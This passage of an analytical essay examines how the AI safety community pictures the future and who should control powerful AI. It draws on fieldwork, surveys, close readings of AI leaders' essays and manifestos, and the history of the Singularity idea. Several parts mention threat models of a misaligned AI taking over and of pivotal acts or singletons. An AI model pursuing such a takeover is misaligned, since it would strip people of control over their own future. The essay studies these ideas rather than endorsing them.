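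Ahmed discussed fiction and power more directly in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the podcast Overthink. She describes the community's canon as non-fiction: *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's books on effective altruism and the far future. She doesn't include HPMOR, but if Alexander is right about the MIT students, some people may have preferred to tell an academic about the philosophy instead.

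She noticed what she calls a "hero narrative" among people doing limited technical work, such as finding ways to mark text written by AI. They described this work as part of how humanity would reach utopia. The narrative resembles the plot of many novels, but people have seen themselves as heroes in all sorts of movements, including ones with no interest in science fiction.

Ahmed is mostly concerned with the power the community already has through its money and its access to policymakers. She also heard members say that even if AGI turned out badly, it would be better coming from the United States than from China. She thinks they ignore the authoritarian tendencies of democracies. This is good evidence that some members see AI as a contest between countries, but she doesn't say how many, and she is a critic who regards much of the field as hype.

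She also kept meeting people in effective altruism clothing who told her, "I don't agree with all the ideas, but I really like the community." So someone who knows the references and goes to the parties may not believe in pivotal acts, or even in superintelligence.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a study published by the research organisation FAR.AI, is based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked them what they thought would happen and how people might prevent a catastrophe, and told them to give their own views rather than defer to others. The most common story was that a misaligned AI takes over, but some people questioned it, and others worried more about inequality, political instability or a gradual loss of human influence. This suggests that people in the community are free to reject its most common picture of disaster.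 Nobody from MIRI, the organisation most closely associated with pivotal acts, took part. The interviewer didn't ask what people read, or who they thought should control AI.

The writer Jasmine Sun does informal fieldwork among people who build AI in San Francisco, attending their parties and interviewing members of different factions. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she discussed their fear of a "permanent underclass", made up of everyone who has no stake in AI by the time it can do most work. This picture of concentrated power has spread through a half-joking catchphrase rather than a novel. It also gives people a reason to join an AI company quickly, whether or not they like what the company might do with its power.

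Most AI researchers don't share the safety community's vocabulary. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek power and resources. The experts who worried least about catastrophe were the least familiar with AI safety terms. Learning the terms may have made people more worried, or people who were already worried may have been more likely to seek them out.

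The same survey comes closest to testing how a vivid scenario affects AI experts. It randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts, including an excerpt from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* chosen for its emotional picture of the near future. With about 28 people per text, it could reliably detect only differences of at least about three-quarters of a standard deviation, two or three times the usual effect of a story. It also measured reactions to arguments about safety, not views about who should hold power.

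Ahmed may eventually provide more direct evidence. She has begun fieldwork on the utopias and dystopias that American AI engineers imagine, and has given a talk called *Fan Fiction, Science Fiction, and the Epistemic Community of AI Safety* at LUMA, an arts centre in France. She could be the first researcher known to ask people in this community both what they read and who they think should control AI.

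### Reading leaders' essays

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's short *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's much longer *Machines of Loving Grace*. Barkett finds that both writers distance themselves from hype and then make enormous predictions, present advanced AI as the next step in human history, mention risks without letting them change the conclusion, and make companies like their own seem indispensable without mentioning competitors or investors.

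Amodei writes that he wants to avoid "sci-fi baggage" and criticises AI leaders who talk as if they had to bring about the future single-handedly, "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". Barkett replies that Amodei then predicts a doubled human lifespan and the lasting triumph of democracy, and uses Banks's novel to suggest that humanity was heading towards democracy anyway. On this reading, citing the novel makes a political plan look like the natural course of history.

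Barkett argues that the similarity comes partly from the companies' position, because rivals with such different cultures would otherwise have described different futures. This is his weakest step. Amodei led research at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, so he and Altman had years of shared conversations to draw on. Barkett also doesn't compare their essays with one by someone in a different position, such as the head of a drug company, who might make the same four moves.

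Barkett acknowledges that his method can't show whether readers accept the vision, and he calls the essays attempts to create an imaginary, not proof that people already share one. Close reading also can't show what the writers believe, since Altman could have written the same essay because he believed it or because he needed to raise money.

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compare three manifestos and pay more attention to who would be in charge. In *The Problem* (2025), MIRI warns that superintelligence would destroy humanity and calls for an international "off switch". In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen trusts entrepreneurs and markets, and dismisses critics as people frightened by *Frankenstein* or *The Terminator*. DAIR's research philosophy (2022) would give marginalised communities more power, including the power to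 refuse a technology. Oldenburg and Papyshev think all three manifestos treat the future as nearly fixed unless people adopt the solution each one prefers.

The comparison concludes that MIRI favours centralised control by experts. That seems roughly right, but MIRI wants governments to exercise the control, and to use it to stop superintelligence rather than build it first. By 2025 MIRI, whose co-founder made "burn all GPUs" famous, was publicly asking for something closer to a treaty. Because the comparison uses only one text from each camp, it can't show how many people in a camp agree with its text.

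Academic papers give less attention to who would hold power. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that few considered politics or the power of big technology companies. They searched in September 2024 and left out blogs and forums, where the safety community does much of its arguing, so they would have missed Critch's posts and the later report on AI-enabled coups.

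### From a story collection to a research institute

The Singularity is a good example of how an idea from fiction can spread through this community, because people published something at nearly every stage of its spread. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, wrote about it in *Omni* magazine in 1983. In his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), a few people emerge from being frozen in time to find that everyone else vanished at a time when technology was improving faster than anybody could follow.

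In a 1993 paper Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and "the Singularity" became shorthand among enthusiasts on mailing lists. In 1996 the teenage Yudkowsky opened an essay called "Staring into the Singularity" with a nonfiction passage from a collection of Vinge's stories. In it Vinge explains why writers get stuck when they try to describe minds much cleverer than their own, an argument he came to by trying to write a story.

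The Singularity next became a test of membership. In 1998 Yudkowsky wrote, "My first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity", as quoted in the magazine Arc. Two years later he published "The Singularitarian Principles", which set out what someone had to believe and do to count as a Singularitarian. Members had to work towards the Singularity as well as believe it would happen.

The idea that the first superintelligence would determine what happened to everybody became a premise in planning in 2000, when Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became MIRI. He soon decided that superintelligence could be disastrous, but he kept the premise. In a 2004 plan, "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", he proposed that this first AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, and then act on it. He was planning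 for something like a singleton, but he wanted to keep its programmers from ruling the world, and one of his stated aims was to avoid "hijacking the destiny of humankind".

The idea also reached investors. Hassabis and his future co-founder Shane Legg spoke at the institute's 2010 Singularity Summit and through it met Peter Thiel, who invested in DeepMind. Torres told Hendrix that DeepMind's founders started the company because of ideas they had encountered in this movement. That may be true of Legg, but Hassabis's interest in AI was much older.

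There is little public record after that, because AI companies rarely publish their early strategy documents. The OpenAI emails came out only because of a lawsuit. No known document shows that a company made a particular decision because its leaders expected a Singularity. The Singularity Institute dropped "Singularity" from its name in 2013.

Vinge's novel contains no strategy for Yudkowsky to copy. The survivors never find out for certain what happened to everyone else, let alone who was in charge. The novel may have helped spread the idea of a sudden, decisive change, but the question of who should control that change came later, in essays and plans.

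### What would count against an imaginary

A researcher could probably find a sociotechnical imaginary in almost any organisation with funding and a stated purpose. Carrigan (2021), in *The voyages of concepts*, points out how many elements Jasanoff put into her one-sentence definition, and particularly doubts how well the "collective" part works outside the study of whole societies. With so many elements, a writer can emphasise whichever ones fit. Nerlich (2015) noted in a blog post that the term had become very popular, and the Harvard STS Program warns that concepts lose their meaning when people apply them indiscriminately.

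To avoid this, a researcher could describe the picture before collecting the evidence. For example, they might predict that people in the AI safety community expect a handful of people to decide the future within a few years, and that the community's organisations plan accordingly. Interviewers could then ask members of the community and other AI researchers to describe the first five years after superintelligence. Someone who doesn't know which group each answer came from could record who makes the decisions in it. If members' answers were no more alike than the other researchers' answers, the members wouldn't share a distinctive picture. The prediction would also fail if their organisations' spending and hiring were unrelated to that picture.

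If outsiders gave the same answers as members, the community's culture wouldn't explain why the picture is common. People might reach it by thinking about the technology, as Russell did with the atomic bomb.

Testing the role of fiction would require comparing groups who do similar work but have read different fiction. Researchers in China who grew up on other novels and have never read HPMOR or Banks would be a good comparison. They also work in a different political system, so a difference in their answers would be hard to attribute to fiction. But if they described the same few people making the same decisions, it would be hard to argue that the novels had much influence.
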